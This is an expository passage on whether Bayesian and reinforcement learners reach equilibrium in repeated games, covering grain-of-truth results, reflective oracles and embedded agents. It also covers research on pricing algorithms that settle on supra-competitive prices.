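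Cromwell's rule does not help here. The players may give positive probability to every range of tastes, and they may even know the distribution from which chance drew them. Any single taste has probability zero, but so does the exact bias of a coin, and a learner can still forecast a coin's next flip well because coins with nearly the same bias behave in nearly the same way. But two versions of B with nearly the same tastes can make opposite choices. *Belief Learning* describes players who each know how the other's strategy depends on the other's tastes. They keep using the record to narrow down each other's tastes, but never enough to work out the next move.

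The failure may also do A little harm. If A cannot find a pattern in B's choices, A may as well treat B as a fair coin and will roughly break even. Foster and Young count that as bad prediction, because B's strategy in each round is a definite move, not a coin toss. They also point out that observed average behaviour could match the equilibrium. The argument also depends on strict optimisation. A player willing to randomise when two options are within a penny of each other doesn't need the exact coincidence.

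### Learning only what optimal players do

Nachbar's theorem requires that players can learn any pair of strategies in their sets. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that this demands too much, because to reach equilibrium players need to learn only the play that results when both optimise.

Norman's example is a game in which two players gain if they choose different sides, and gain most if the row player shows heads and the column player tails:

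| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row shows heads | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Row shows tails | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The evil twin of a row player who always shows heads is a column player who also always shows heads. Both then get nothing in every round. The twin harms itself as much as it harms the row player, since it could earn 2 a round by switching to tails. A column player who optimises and has learned what the row player does would never behave like this. The row player can therefore give the twin probability zero and still learn everything that will actually happen.

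An opponent upsets Norman's weaker condition only if it is what he calls an "evil genius", which harms the other player while doing the best it can for itself. Whether such an opponent can exist depends on the game's payoffs. In this game, a row player who can pick only one move gets 2 when the opponent replies in its own interest. That is more than the 2/3 the row player could get against the most harmful mixture, so the argument fails. In matching pennies, the evil twin is already an evil genius, because the opponent's best reply is always the worst one for the player.

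Norman proves that if players satisfy this weaker condition and their sets contain nearly best responses, play eventually resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium. In the first of his two examples, two players want to make the same choice, and each starts with a uniform prior over strategies with limited memory. If the limit is large enough and both players know it, the set contains nearly best responses to the play that actually occurs. The second example comes from Sandroni's work on "principled players", who believe that the opponent will reciprocate cooperation. Under suitable beliefs of this kind, always cooperating is best, so each player's cooperation confirms the other's belief.

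In matching pennies and rock–paper–scissors, the impossibility still holds if the players are impatient. It also holds at any level of patience if every nearly optimal pair of strategies in the sets always gives every move some probability. So Norman's result helps mainly in games where players have something to coordinate on, and much less in games where one player's gain is the other's loss.

A prior that assumes opponents optimise may leave out those who act against their own interests, such as a vandal who ruins goods at their own expense, or a faulty program. The assumption is reasonable if the opponent is known to optimise. Otherwise, a learner with this prior could learn to work with a sensible partner and still be unable to recognise a foolish one.

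### Less than a grain of truth

Another reply is to weaken Kalai and Lehrer's condition. Sandroni's paper on convergence to equilibrium gives an example in which two players reach equilibrium even though each assigns probability zero to the actual course of play. The row player chooses top or bottom, and the column player chooses left or right. Each player gets 2 if they play top and left, 1 if they play bottom and right, and nothing otherwise. Each models the other as a coin of unknown bias, with a uniform prior over the bias.

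The row player starts with a probability of 1/2 for left. Top is the better choice whenever that probability is above 1/3, so the row player chooses top, and the column player chooses left for the same reason. Each round makes both players more confident that the other will repeat its move, so they choose top and left every time. Yet both gave probability zero to this continuing forever, just as a learner with a uniform prior gives probability zero to endless heads. Absolute continuity fails completely, but the forecasts for any fixed number of rounds ahead become accurate, which is enough for the players to keep choosing well. Each player here behaves like a coin that always lands on the same side, whereas in matching pennies the same prior leads both players to behave in ways that no coin could.

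Ehud Lehrer and Rann Smorodinsky looked for conditions that require a prior to put weight only near the opponent's strategy. This works only if "near" is defined quite strictly. In the version that Nachbar describes, two strategies are close if, after every history that could arise, the probabilities they give to each move differ by no more than a small percentage. Two strategies that agree for a thousand rounds and then differ sharply are not close in this sense. A learner that has considered only one of them can forecast well until that point and badly afterwards if the opponent is playing the other.

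Sandroni found a condition that, under an additional assumption about behaviour, is necessary and sufficient for play and forecasts to approach equilibrium over any fixed number of rounds. The condition is that the players' beliefs can be adjusted to satisfy absolute continuity while, in almost every situation that arises, the near-term forecasts hardly change and the players' strategies remain nearly best responses. In the coordination example, it is enough to change each player's belief so that, from some late round on, the player is certain of the other's move.

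This condition also shows that weakening absolute continuity gains little. Whenever play approaches equilibrium, players with slightly different beliefs that satisfy absolute continuity would have behaved the same way, and their choices would have been nearly optimal. The learner doesn't need a literal grain of truth, but its beliefs must be very close to ones that have it. According to Levy, critics have objected that absolute continuity requires too much coordination between the players and that typical beliefs don't satisfy it.

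A designer can choose a prior with the opponent in mind. According to Norman, Yuichi Noguchi constructed priors that let a player learn any strategy up to a finite level of complexity. Noguchi also constructed priors that lead to approximate equilibrium when payoffs vary slightly and players respond smoothly instead of always taking the best option. Smooth responses matter because they let a player randomise between options that aren't exactly tied.

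Researchers have begun to apply these results to language models. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) considers agents that update their beliefs about opponents' strategies by Bayes' rule and gradually learn to respond optimally. It proves that, under conditions the paper describes as mild, such agents reach Nash equilibrium play along the path the game takes, without extra training or coordination. These conditions are hard to check for a particular pair of language models, because nobody writes down a language model's prior over its opponents, so a designer can't inspect it to see which strategies it leaves out.

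## Can agents have beliefs wide enough to include one another?

A theorist can write down a prior and work out what it excludes, although nobody can inspect a language model's prior. The grain of truth problem is to construct a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs over that same class.

A class of strategies can be too narrow or too wide to be useful. If each player's class contains only that player's strategy from some Nash equilibrium, it contains a best response, but the players have nothing to learn. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, and Wyeth and colleagues point out that a player usually cannot define a useful prior over it.

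Classes in between tend to stop containing their own best responses when someone adds strategies to them. Kalai and Lehrer's grim triggers, which defect forever once anyone has defected, do contain their own best responses. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) observe in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that adding tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, destroys this property. Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 and 0 if only one player defects), with the same discounting. Suppose a player thinks it 90 percent likely that the other always defects and almost 10 percent likely that the other plays tit for tat. The best plan is to defect once and, if the other cooperated, cooperate from then on. This is worth about 11.9, compared with 11.1 for cooperating at the start. But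 no grim trigger returns to cooperating after a defection, and tit for tat never defects first, so the best plan is outside the class.

A designer could add the missing plan, but Meulemans and colleagues explain why the designer may have to keep adding plans forever. Once one player's beliefs include the new plan, that player's best response may change to a plan the other player has not considered. Adding that plan to the other player's beliefs changes their best response, and so on. The class has to be a fixed point, meaning it already contains every plan this process would add.

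### Why AIXI gives no weight to its own kind

Even the obvious candidate, the class of everything a computer could do, leaves out some agents. AIXI, the idealised agent with unlimited computing power, gives positive weight to every environment that a program can simulate, and therefore to every opponent that is an ordinary program, but it gives no weight to another AIXI.

For any forecasting rule, some strategy always takes whichever action the rule gives a lower probability, which is also why a prior over every strategy fails. If the rule is a program that always finishes its calculations, that strategy is a program too. So no program that always finishes can learn to predict all the others. AIXI can learn to predict them all only because no program can compute AIXI. But this means no program can simulate an environment that contains a second AIXI, so that environment is outside AIXI's class,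 and the theorems that guarantee accurate forecasts do not apply.

AIXI's class of environments includes its forecasting rule. A program can approach AIXI's forecasts from below by running all the candidate environments for longer and longer, and the class admits any environment that can be approximated this way. But no program can approach AIXI's choice of actions in this way. Leike and colleagues call this typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

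Extra computing power alone doesn't solve the problem. Theorists sometimes equip programs with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can settle, such as whether a given program will ever halt. An agent that weighs all programs with a halting oracle needs a stronger oracle to work out its own best actions. An agent that weighs all programs with that stronger oracle needs a still stronger one, and so on. Agents at each level can have beliefs that include agents from lower levels, but not agents at their own level.

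### Two programs that simulate each other

Agents that know each other's code might try to predict each other by running it. In matching pennies, the Matcher's program would run the Mismatcher's and show the same side, while the Mismatcher's program would run the Matcher's and show the opposite side. To choose its first move, the Matcher starts a copy of the Mismatcher, which starts a copy of the Matcher, and so on, so no copy ever produces a move. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by reasoning about what Westley expects him to think.

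No pair of definite moves would satisfy both programs in matching pennies, but the regress occurs even when the players' interests agree. Suppose both players win when they show the same side, and each program runs the other and copies its move. Both showing heads would be consistent, as would both showing tails, but neither program finishes simulating the other, so neither makes a move. Stopping the simulation at some depth and using a guess there does produce a move, but each player then models an opponent who thinks one step less far ahead than the real one.

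### Reflective oracles

In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced an oracle that answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle. The programs may also flip coins. A query names a machine T, an input x and a number p, and the question is whether T, given x, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. Leike and colleagues' definition has two rules:

- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is yes.
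- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the answer is no.

In every other case the answer may be yes, no or random.

Take a machine that outputs 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever without an output. The oracle must answer yes for any p below 0.5 and no for any p above 0.7. In between, it may give either answer or randomise. Wyeth and colleagues use a stricter version, in which the oracle has a single threshold in that range, say 0.6. It answers yes for every p below the threshold and no for every p above it, and can randomise only when p is exactly 0.6. In effect, the oracle supplies an output for the runs that never finish.

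A program can therefore find out how another program will behave without running it, which avoids a regress of programs simulating each other. It first queries p = 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range. Ten queries narrow the probability down to within a thousandth.

The oracle's random answers defeat diagonalisation, the trick of writing a program that does the opposite of any prediction about it. Consider a machine that queries the oracle about itself, with p set to one half, and outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. It always outputs the symbol that the oracle's answer implies is less likely. Let a be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If a were below one half, the machine would output 1 more than half the time, and the rules would require a to be 1. If a were above one half,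 the machine would output 1 less than half the time, and the rules would require a to be 0. Only a = 1/2 is consistent, so the oracle must answer yes or no with equal probability. The machine then outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the threshold where the rules allow a random answer.

The same reasoning applies to matching pennies. Suppose the Matcher shows heads if the oracle reports that the Mismatcher shows heads with probability above one half, and the Mismatcher shows tails if the oracle reports the same of the Matcher. If the Mismatcher favoured heads, the Matcher would always show heads, so the Mismatcher would always show tails. If the Mismatcher favoured tails, the Matcher would always show tails, so the Mismatcher would always show heads. Both cases are contradictory, so the Mismatcher must show heads exactly half the time. Similar steps give the same result for the Matcher,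 so with the oracle both players play the game's only Nash equilibrium.

When the players want to match each other, three outcomes are consistent: both show heads, both show tails, or both toss fair coins. The rules allow the oracle to pick any of them. Players who share an oracle get the same pick, but players with different oracles might not, so one could show heads and the other tails even though neither oracle made an error.

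### From the oracle to a grain of truth

Given a reflective oracle, Wyeth and colleagues can build the class in four steps:

1. Take every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. There are only countably many programs, so a prior can give every strategy on the list a positive weight. Ordinary programs are on the list too, as programs that never use the oracle.
2. A player who holds such a prior expects an opponent to behave like the weighted average of all these strategies. A program can calculate that average to any accuracy by querying the oracle about each strategy, so the average is itself on the list. (The usual simplicity priors need a more elaborate construction, because a program can only approach their weights from below.)
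3. To find a best response, a program calculates what each move is worth. More decimal places will never prove that two moves are exactly tied, so it leaves the comparison to the oracle. With values between 0 and 1, it describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability (value of heads − value of tails + 1)/2, and queries whether this is above one half. The answer is yes if heads is better and no if tails is better. If they are tied, any answer will do.
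4. The best response is therefore a program with access to the oracle. It was on the list from the start, and every player's prior gives it some weight.

Leike and two colleagues made the central argument in 2016, for environments rather than for strategies, and concluded that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of those three, say that the 2016 paper did not fully correctly formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. Leike and colleagues suggested that players could meet the theorem's conditions, but they neither constructed the class of strategies nor gave a proof. They also said that every player must know that the others are Bayesian, which turns out to be unnecessary.

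The later paper closes these gaps. Bayesian players meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions if they know the game, repeat it forever and give weight to every strategy on the list, so their play approaches equilibrium in the sense of that theorem. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future eventually show each side about half the time without being told to randomise.

### Games that the players do not know

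Players who also have to learn the rules may never approach equilibrium, even with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example from matching pennies in which neither player knows what game it is playing, or that anyone else is there. The Matcher repeats heads, heads, tails forever and wins two rounds in three. The Mismatcher always shows heads and wins the third. Either could win every round by changing its moves. But each has the kind of dogmatic prior Leike and Hutter describe, favouring its own routine, so neither tries anything else.

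Thompson sampling solves this. The strategy is itself a program with access to the oracle, so other players' beliefs can include it. This is true at least when the prior's weights sum to one and a program can calculate the prior to any accuracy. Both papers prove that if all the players use Thompson sampling, the probability that a given player is within ε of a best response approaches 1. This result holds in any game that a program can simulate, including games that never repeat.

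This result is weaker than it sounds, because two players who have ruined each other while exploring count as a success, just as the disabled robot did. Leike and colleagues add that the players typically don't learn what would happen if they made moves they have stopped making.

### The best responses that are missing

Nachbar's theorem implies that this class must violate one of his conditions. The class satisfies learnability and consistency, and it contains the simple variants of each strategy. It violates his requirement that for every strategy that randomises, the class also contain a pure strategy that only makes moves the randomising strategy plays with more than some minimum probability. Wyeth and colleagues list this requirement separately, as purity.

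The proof of the violation uses another contrarian strategy. The programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In round t, the contrarian queries whether program t would show heads with probability above one half, and does the opposite. If program t is pure, the contrarian is certain to differ from it in that round. So every pure strategy in the class makes at least one move that the contrarian would never make, and none of them can be the contrarian's companion.

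The evil twin argument still works against pure strategies, none of which is a best response here. But Nachbar's last step, which extends the argument from pure strategies to randomised ones, requires the companions. A Bayesian player always has a pure best response, since any fixed way of breaking ties is as good as a random one. That pure strategy is typically outside the class, which includes it only if it is modified to let the oracle break ties. A player that broke ties by its own rule could therefore fall outside everyone else's beliefs, even though it would expect to do just as well.

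Foster and Young's impossibility result depends on ties between moves having probability zero when the players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it cannot include arbitrary real-valued payoffs. The oracle also assigns outputs to programs that never finish, and this can shift the players' beliefs enough to make two moves exactly equal in value. This reply avoids Foster and Young's assumption but does not show that it is unreasonable. There is no obvious reason why the strength of a person's preferences should be a number that a program can compute.

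### Agents that also predict themselves

AIXI and its descendants treat their own behaviour as separate from the world they are learning about. Meulemans and colleagues drop this separation. Their "embedded" agents have hypotheses about whole universes, each of which generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent learns what it tends to do the same way it learns about anything else, and its own actions become evidence about other agents.

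This changes what counts as a best response. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once and believes the other player will make the same choice with probability c. Cooperating is then worth 3c on average, and defecting is worth c + 5(1 − c). Cooperating is better when c is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. An agent facing an exact copy of itself therefore cooperates, whereas both copies defect in the only Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues define embedded equilibria, in which each player responds optimally to beliefs that may link its own choice to the others'. They prove that embedded agents with a grain of truth converge to an approximate, subjective form of such an equilibrium.

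The cooperation comes from evidential decision theory, which rates an action by the outcome the agent would expect if it learned it had taken that action. Causal decision theory counts only the action's effects, so it recommends defecting even against a copy of the agent. Philosophers still dispute which theory is right. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential theory partly because it makes this cooperation possible, and partly because today's large predictive models estimate the kind of conditional probabilities it uses.

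Self-prediction also brings back the problem of dividing zero by zero, because an agent that is certain it will never take some action cannot calculate what would follow if it did. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", which means the agent must give some positive probability to every possible history, including its own actions. The agent can meet this requirement with a single hypothesis in which everything happens at random.

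An agent whose prior favours short programs leans towards believing that other agents resemble it. If its own program takes 1,000 bits to write down, a universe containing two copies of it takes little more than 1,000 bits to describe, while one containing two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. The prior therefore favours the universe with two copies by a factor of up to 2^1000. The universe with unrelated programs still has positive probability, but the agent might need a thousand bits of evidence to recognise that another agent is unlike it.

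An embedded agent needs a grain of truth about universes that contain the agent itself. Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles can supply it. They also propose an alternative oracle that answers questions only about the forecasts of one universal mixture. This oracle doesn't assign behaviour to programs that never finish, but every agent that uses it must have the same prior. A program may also make only a limited number of queries before each output, which rules out exact planning over an endless future. Agents still converge if they plan further and further ahead with shrinking errors.

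Using a construction based on Leike and Hutter's dogmatic beliefs, Meulemans and colleagues prove that with an unfortunate choice of programming language for the prior, an agent that always plans the same number of steps ahead never converges to a best response in some environments, even though it has a grain of truth. The simplest such agent is Self-AIXI, an earlier design that considers one action at a time and relies on its self-model to predict what it will do afterwards. It can reject a route that leads to reward only after two good moves, because it expects to choose the second one badly. A prior that is adequate for predicting other agents can therefore still cause failure through what it predicts about the agent's own actions.

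### Is the problem solved?

Wyeth and colleagues say they have solved the grain of truth problem. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) cite both reflective-oracle papers as "recent progress" but say that finding a "general and natural" class is still an open problem. They do not explain what would make a class natural.

Part of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires a class that contains its own Bayesian best responses, and Wyeth and colleagues have such a class that includes every computable strategy. Kosoy and Pathak ask for a learner that belongs to the class and has low regret against every strategy in it. If regret means the shortfall from the best strategy against that opponent, counted from the first round, no class this wide can meet Kosoy and Pathak's requirement. In the prisoner's dilemma,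 it would contain one opponent who cooperates forever if the player cooperated in the first round and defects forever otherwise, and another who does the reverse. A player who opens with the wrong move gets at most 1 a round afterwards instead of 5. The player can't know in advance which opponent it faces, so no learner has low regret against both. A class that meets the requirement would have to leave out some of these unforgiving strategies.

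The most serious objection to calling the class natural is that all players must consult the same reflective oracle. Reflective oracles do reduce the coordination of beliefs that critics of absolute continuity objected to, because players can have very different priors over the list. But there are many such oracles, and for any probability distribution over sequences, however uncomputable, some reflective oracle makes it computable. An opponent with a different oracle may therefore follow a strategy that is not on the player's list. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared-oracle assumption critical and find it hard to see how anyone could justify it. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. For rivals who have never met, it seems to bring back the coordination requirement that the critics objected to.

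Computation is a further obstacle. Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answers. The program builds a table of answers to the first k queries, with each probability rounded to a multiple of 1/2^k. It checks the table by running the machines for k steps, extends it by one query, and backtracks whenever no extension passes the check. Every entry eventually settles, but we cannot tell when it has. The number of possible tables also grows very fast, reaching about 10^30 at ten queries, although the search need not visit them all.

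Learning is faster than one might expect if we ignore the computation it requires. By the ln(1/w) bound, an opponent whose program is 1,000 bits long can add at most about 693 nats to a player's total log loss, the same as the loss from guessing at random for 1,000 rounds of matching pennies. Ideal Bayesian players may even have fairly short programs themselves, since "find the best response to the average of everything" is a short instruction. But this bound applies only to forecasts. The convergence theorems guarantee that play will eventually approach equilibrium, without bounding how many rounds that takes.

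Kosoy and Pathak's standard for an efficient learner, in the simpler problems they study, is much stricter. The learner's running time may grow only polynomially with the size of the problem and the number of rounds, and its average regret per round must shrink at least as fast as some fixed negative power of the number of rounds. Reflective-oracle players fall far short of this standard. A player that stops the approximation early enough to make a move is an ordinary program, so a slightly slower program can run it and do the opposite of what it predicts. That would be tolerable if the player's beliefs still covered every opponent with the same computing budget as its own, including itself, but reflective oracles do not provide such a class of opponents for players that have to stop.

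## What goes wrong when reinforcement learners treat rivals as part of the environment?

Programs that have to act in real time cannot consult a reflective oracle, and many of them do not model other learners. A reinforcement learner tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually favours the actions that bring the highest rewards. The standard theory describes its surroundings as a Markov decision process. In each round the learner observes a state and chooses an action, and fixed probabilities then determine its reward and the next state. When several learners share a market or a game, the simplest approach is independent learning, in which each learner treats the others as part of these fixed surroundings and so does not account for rivals that change their behaviour as they learn.

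### Q-learning and a moving target

Q-learning, which Watkins proposed in 1989, is a popular method of reinforcement learning. The learner keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The number estimates the total discounted reward from taking that action in that state and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the learner has received a reward r and reached the next state s′, it updates one entry:

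new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and δ is the discount factor. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the latest experience. The learner usually takes the action with the highest entry, but sometimes it picks one at random to keep testing the others.

This rule takes a running average, which is sensible if what it estimates stays the same. Suppose the Matcher in matching pennies uses Q-learning with a single state, a discount factor of 0 and a learning rate of 0.1. If the Mismatcher shows heads 70 percent of the time, the Matcher's entries hover around +0.4 for heads and −0.4 for tails, which are the correct values. If the Mismatcher then switches to showing only tails, the Matcher loses about nine rounds in a row before its entry for heads falls below its entry for tails. By then, a Mismatcher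 that is also learning may be about to switch back. The Matcher has no explicit prior, but it behaves like a learner that has ruled out adaptive opponents.

A single Q-learner in a Markov decision process converges to the optimal policy under certain conditions, one of which is that it keeps trying every action in every state. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, explain why this guarantee fails in repeated games. When rivals experiment or learn, they change the learner's rewards, so its best policy keeps changing too. Nobody can guarantee in advance that several Q-learners will converge, or that they will play well against one another if they do. Later guarantees tend to depend on a condition about the other players. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, describe a common type of result in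 research on competing sellers, in which the market reaches equilibrium efficiently if every seller uses one particular algorithm.

Independent learning can still work well, because rivals may stop changing. If all the learners experiment less and less, their behaviour becomes almost fixed, and each learner's assumption that the others are fixed becomes almost true. Nearly all the Q-learners that Calvano and colleagues simulated settled into stable behaviour. In about half the runs of their main experiment, each learner's final strategy was a best response to the other's.

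### Two sellers who leave each other out

In 1975, long before pricing software was common, Alan Kirman studied a simpler version of the problem, in which two sellers do not realise that their sales depend on each other's choices. Each seller estimates a demand curve from its own experience, makes the choice that should maximise its next profit, and then updates the estimate. According to *The Long Run Outcomes and Global Dynamics of a Duopoly Game* (Bischi, Chiarella and Kopel, 2004), Kirman showed that the sellers' beliefs may lead the market away from the true equilibrium, to an outcome that depends on where they started.

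Specialists in revenue management, who design pricing systems for businesses such as airlines and hotels, thought that leaving competitors out of a pricing model might not matter. A seller's data come from a market with competitors, so a demand curve fitted to those data might account for competition without modeling it explicitly. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015), in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*, examined this conjecture for two sellers who each use only their own past prices and sales.

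A small example shows when the conjecture holds. Suppose each seller's weekly sales are

sales = 60 − own price + ½ × rival's price

with prices in pounds and no costs. If both sellers know this, the best reply to a rival's price p is (60 + ½p)/2. In the Nash equilibrium, both therefore charge £40, the competitive price, and each earns £1,600 a week. If the sellers could agree on a price to maximise their joint profit, they would choose £60 and earn £1,800 each.

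Now suppose that each seller thinks its sales depend only on its own price. If the rival stays at £40 while a seller tries various prices, the seller finds that its sales are 80 minus its price. The best price on that curve is £40, which is correct. The curve's starting level of 80 already includes the effect of the rival's price, consistent with the conjecture.

Each seller misjudges demand when the two prices move together. Suppose both charge £40 one week and £50 the next. Each sells 40 units and then 35, and concludes that a £10 rise loses it 5 sales. Raising its price alone would have lost it 10, but the rival's rise sent 5 customers back. The line through the two points is sales = 60 − ½ × price, which makes £60 look like the best price. Both sellers therefore charge £60, and each sells 30 units, as predicted. Because the prediction was right, neither sees a reason to change its price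 again. They have settled, without communicating, on the price that maximises their joint profit.

If the prices move in opposite directions, the sellers make the reverse mistake. Suppose one charges £20 while the other charges £40, and they swap the following week. Each sells 60 units at £20 and 30 at £40, so it overestimates how sensitive customers are to price. Each then charges £30, sells the 45 units it expected, and keeps that price, earning less than it would at the competitive price.

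Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how much the rival's price tends to rise in the data when a seller's price rises by £1. The table assumes this number is the same for both sellers.

| Rival's change per £1 | Price they settle on | Weekly profit each | Profit from the true best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| −£1 | £30 | £1,350 | £1,406 |
| £0 | £40 | £1,600 | £1,600 |
| +£0.50 | £48 | £1,728 | £1,764 |
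| +£1 | £60 | £1,800 | £2,025 |

In every row, the sellers' forecasts are right at the prices they charge, so each row is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. In every row except the second, each seller could earn more by changing its price, but it doesn't try because its current price is the best one under the demand curve it believes in.

Cooper and colleagues found that sellers' prices may converge to the competitive price, the joint-profit price, or one of many other prices determined by the initial conditions, depending on what the sellers know and how they estimate. However, Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) point out in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* that this result establishes which prices can last, but not which of them ordinary sellers would reach. For each target price, Cooper and colleagues constructed a short history, without random variation in demand,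 that would keep the sellers there.

### Experiments that fall into step

In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) simulate two sellers whose algorithms choose which prices to test. Both sellers use UCB (upper confidence bound), which tracks the average profit at each price, adds a bonus that is larger for prices it has seldom tried, and charges the price with the highest total. A monopolist using UCB would eventually find its best price, but each of these sellers has a competitor and treats the effect of the competitor's price as random noise.

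The sellers could choose any of 91 prices from $0.10 to $1.00. The competitive price was $0.40, and the price that maximized the sellers' joint profit was $0.80. Hansen and colleagues ran 500 simulations of 2 million periods for each level of random variation in profits and measured prices over the last 1,000 periods. The median price was between $0.45 and $0.48 when the variation was large, $0.64 at a middle level, and $0.75 when the variation was smallest.

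Prices rose because the two algorithms started making the same moves. Their final prices were within a cent of each other in 3 percent of the simulations with the most noise and in 69 percent of those with the least. Hansen and colleagues prove that this happens in a simple case with two prices and no noise. Suppose the payoffs are those of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with the high price as cooperation and the low price as defection. In the first two periods, each seller tries each price once. Whatever the order, their records are then identical, and since they use the same rule, they choose the same price in every later period. From then on, each seller gets 3 when it chooses the high price and 1 when it chooses the low one. The share of periods with a low price goes to zero, although a seller who undercut the other would get 5.

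The sellers in the simulations also missed large gains. With the least noise, each earned only 81 percent of what it could have earned against its rival's actual prices, compared with 95 percent with the most noise. The result depends heavily on the algorithm. When Hansen and colleagues replaced UCB with a rule that picks a random price 1 percent of the time and otherwise the price with the best average, the median stayed at $0.41 or $0.42 at every noise level. The two sellers' random experiments were independent, which broke the link between their prices.

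Baek and colleagues show that random experiments at the start may not be enough. Their sellers set independent random prices for a while, then stop experimenting. In each later period, they refit a demand curve that omits the rival and charge the best price according to that curve.

In the example above, suppose both sellers start by trying prices close to £30. Because their experiments are independent, each estimates its customers' sensitivity to price about correctly and moves to £37.50, where it expects to sell 37.5 units. But its rival has raised its price too, so each seller sells 41.25 units. When each refits its curve, customers seem less sensitive to price than before, so it raises its price again. With very small initial experiments and a long enough run, both sellers end up at £60. If they start around £50, they stay near that price.

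The sellers need not start at the same price. Baek and colleagues prove that prices end up above the competitive level if every seller starts above its best reply to the others' average price, or if every seller starts below it. In the example, if one seller starts around £50, the other has to start above £42.50. With two sellers, at least a quarter of all possible pairs of starting prices meet the condition. Larger initial experiments bring the final prices closer to the competitive level. The effect also appeared in simulations with different kinds of flats and customers, based on estimated demand for rented flats in the Boston area.

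### Does it pay to ignore a rival?

If ignoring a rival can raise profits, sellers might do it on purpose. Hansen and colleagues raise the possibility that firms have a joint incentive to be "willfully misspecified", which would be a problem for competition law because the firms need not communicate. Wu and Zeevi argue that such an arrangement would not last. They compare "oblivious" sellers, who leave rivals' prices out of their demand curves, with "informed" sellers, who include them. All the sellers experiment by adding random amounts to their prices.

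When oblivious sellers make smaller and smaller experiments, their average prices settle at levels that vary between runs. Most simulated pairs that experimented equally ended above the competitive price. When one seller experimented much more than the other, prices clustered around the competitive level. The seller whose prices vary most learns an almost correct response to its rival, because the rival's small movements hardly disturb its estimates. The others generally keep losing money through their mistakes.

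This gives each seller a reason to experiment more than its rivals. If they all keep experimenting on a fixed scale, prices converge to the competitive level, but the experiments cost money. In the £40 example, a seller that randomly shifts its price by up to £6 either way loses about £12 of its £1,600 each week it does so.

An informed seller can avoid this permanent cost and exploit a rival's ignorance. Suppose both sellers' prices have drifted up to £60 and one seller starts to account for the other's price. It cuts its price to £45 and earns £2,025, while the other's profit falls from £1,800 to £1,350. In Wu and Zeevi's model, becoming informed is the better choice whatever the rival does, and when all sellers are informed, prices converge to the competitive level.

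A pricing contest held in 2017 suggests that the harm from ignoring rivals depends on the market. Van de Geer, den Boer and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Competition*, ran eight teams' pricing programs in 5,000 simulations, in pairs and all together. Programs that assumed a linear demand curve, one of which ignored rivals' prices, did very well in pairs but badly in the larger market. Ignoring competitors did more harm when there were more of them or when customers were more sensitive to price. One of the hardest programs to beat had eleven lines of code and no demand model, and mostly charged the lowest price from the previous period.

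Each of Wu and Zeevi's informed sellers maximises only its revenue in the next period. A seller that plans further ahead against a learning rival may prefer to keep prices high. Baek and colleagues report that *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues) proves that prices rise above the competitive level if one seller commits to a learning algorithm with vanishing average regret and the other approximately optimises against it.

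### Q-learners that punish price cuts

The sellers in Calvano and colleagues' experiment can observe each other's prices and give weight to future profits. Each is a Q-learner that chooses among 15 prices, ranging from a little below the competitive price to a little above the price that maximizes joint profit. The state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so each seller's table has 225 states and 3,375 entries. The sellers choose at random at first, then experiment less and less.

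Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0 percent is the competitive level and 100 percent is the joint maximum. They tried 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the rate at which experimentation declines, with 1,000 runs for each. The average profit was between 70 and 90 percent for every combination, and 85 percent for the one they studied most closely.

To find out why neither seller undercut the other, the researchers let prices settle and then forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The other seller responded by cutting its price too. Both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced that seller's discounted profits by 3 to 4 percent on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. Nobody had programmed the sellers to punish price cuts. Each had learned, as a regularity in its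 environment, that low prices are followed by poor profits.

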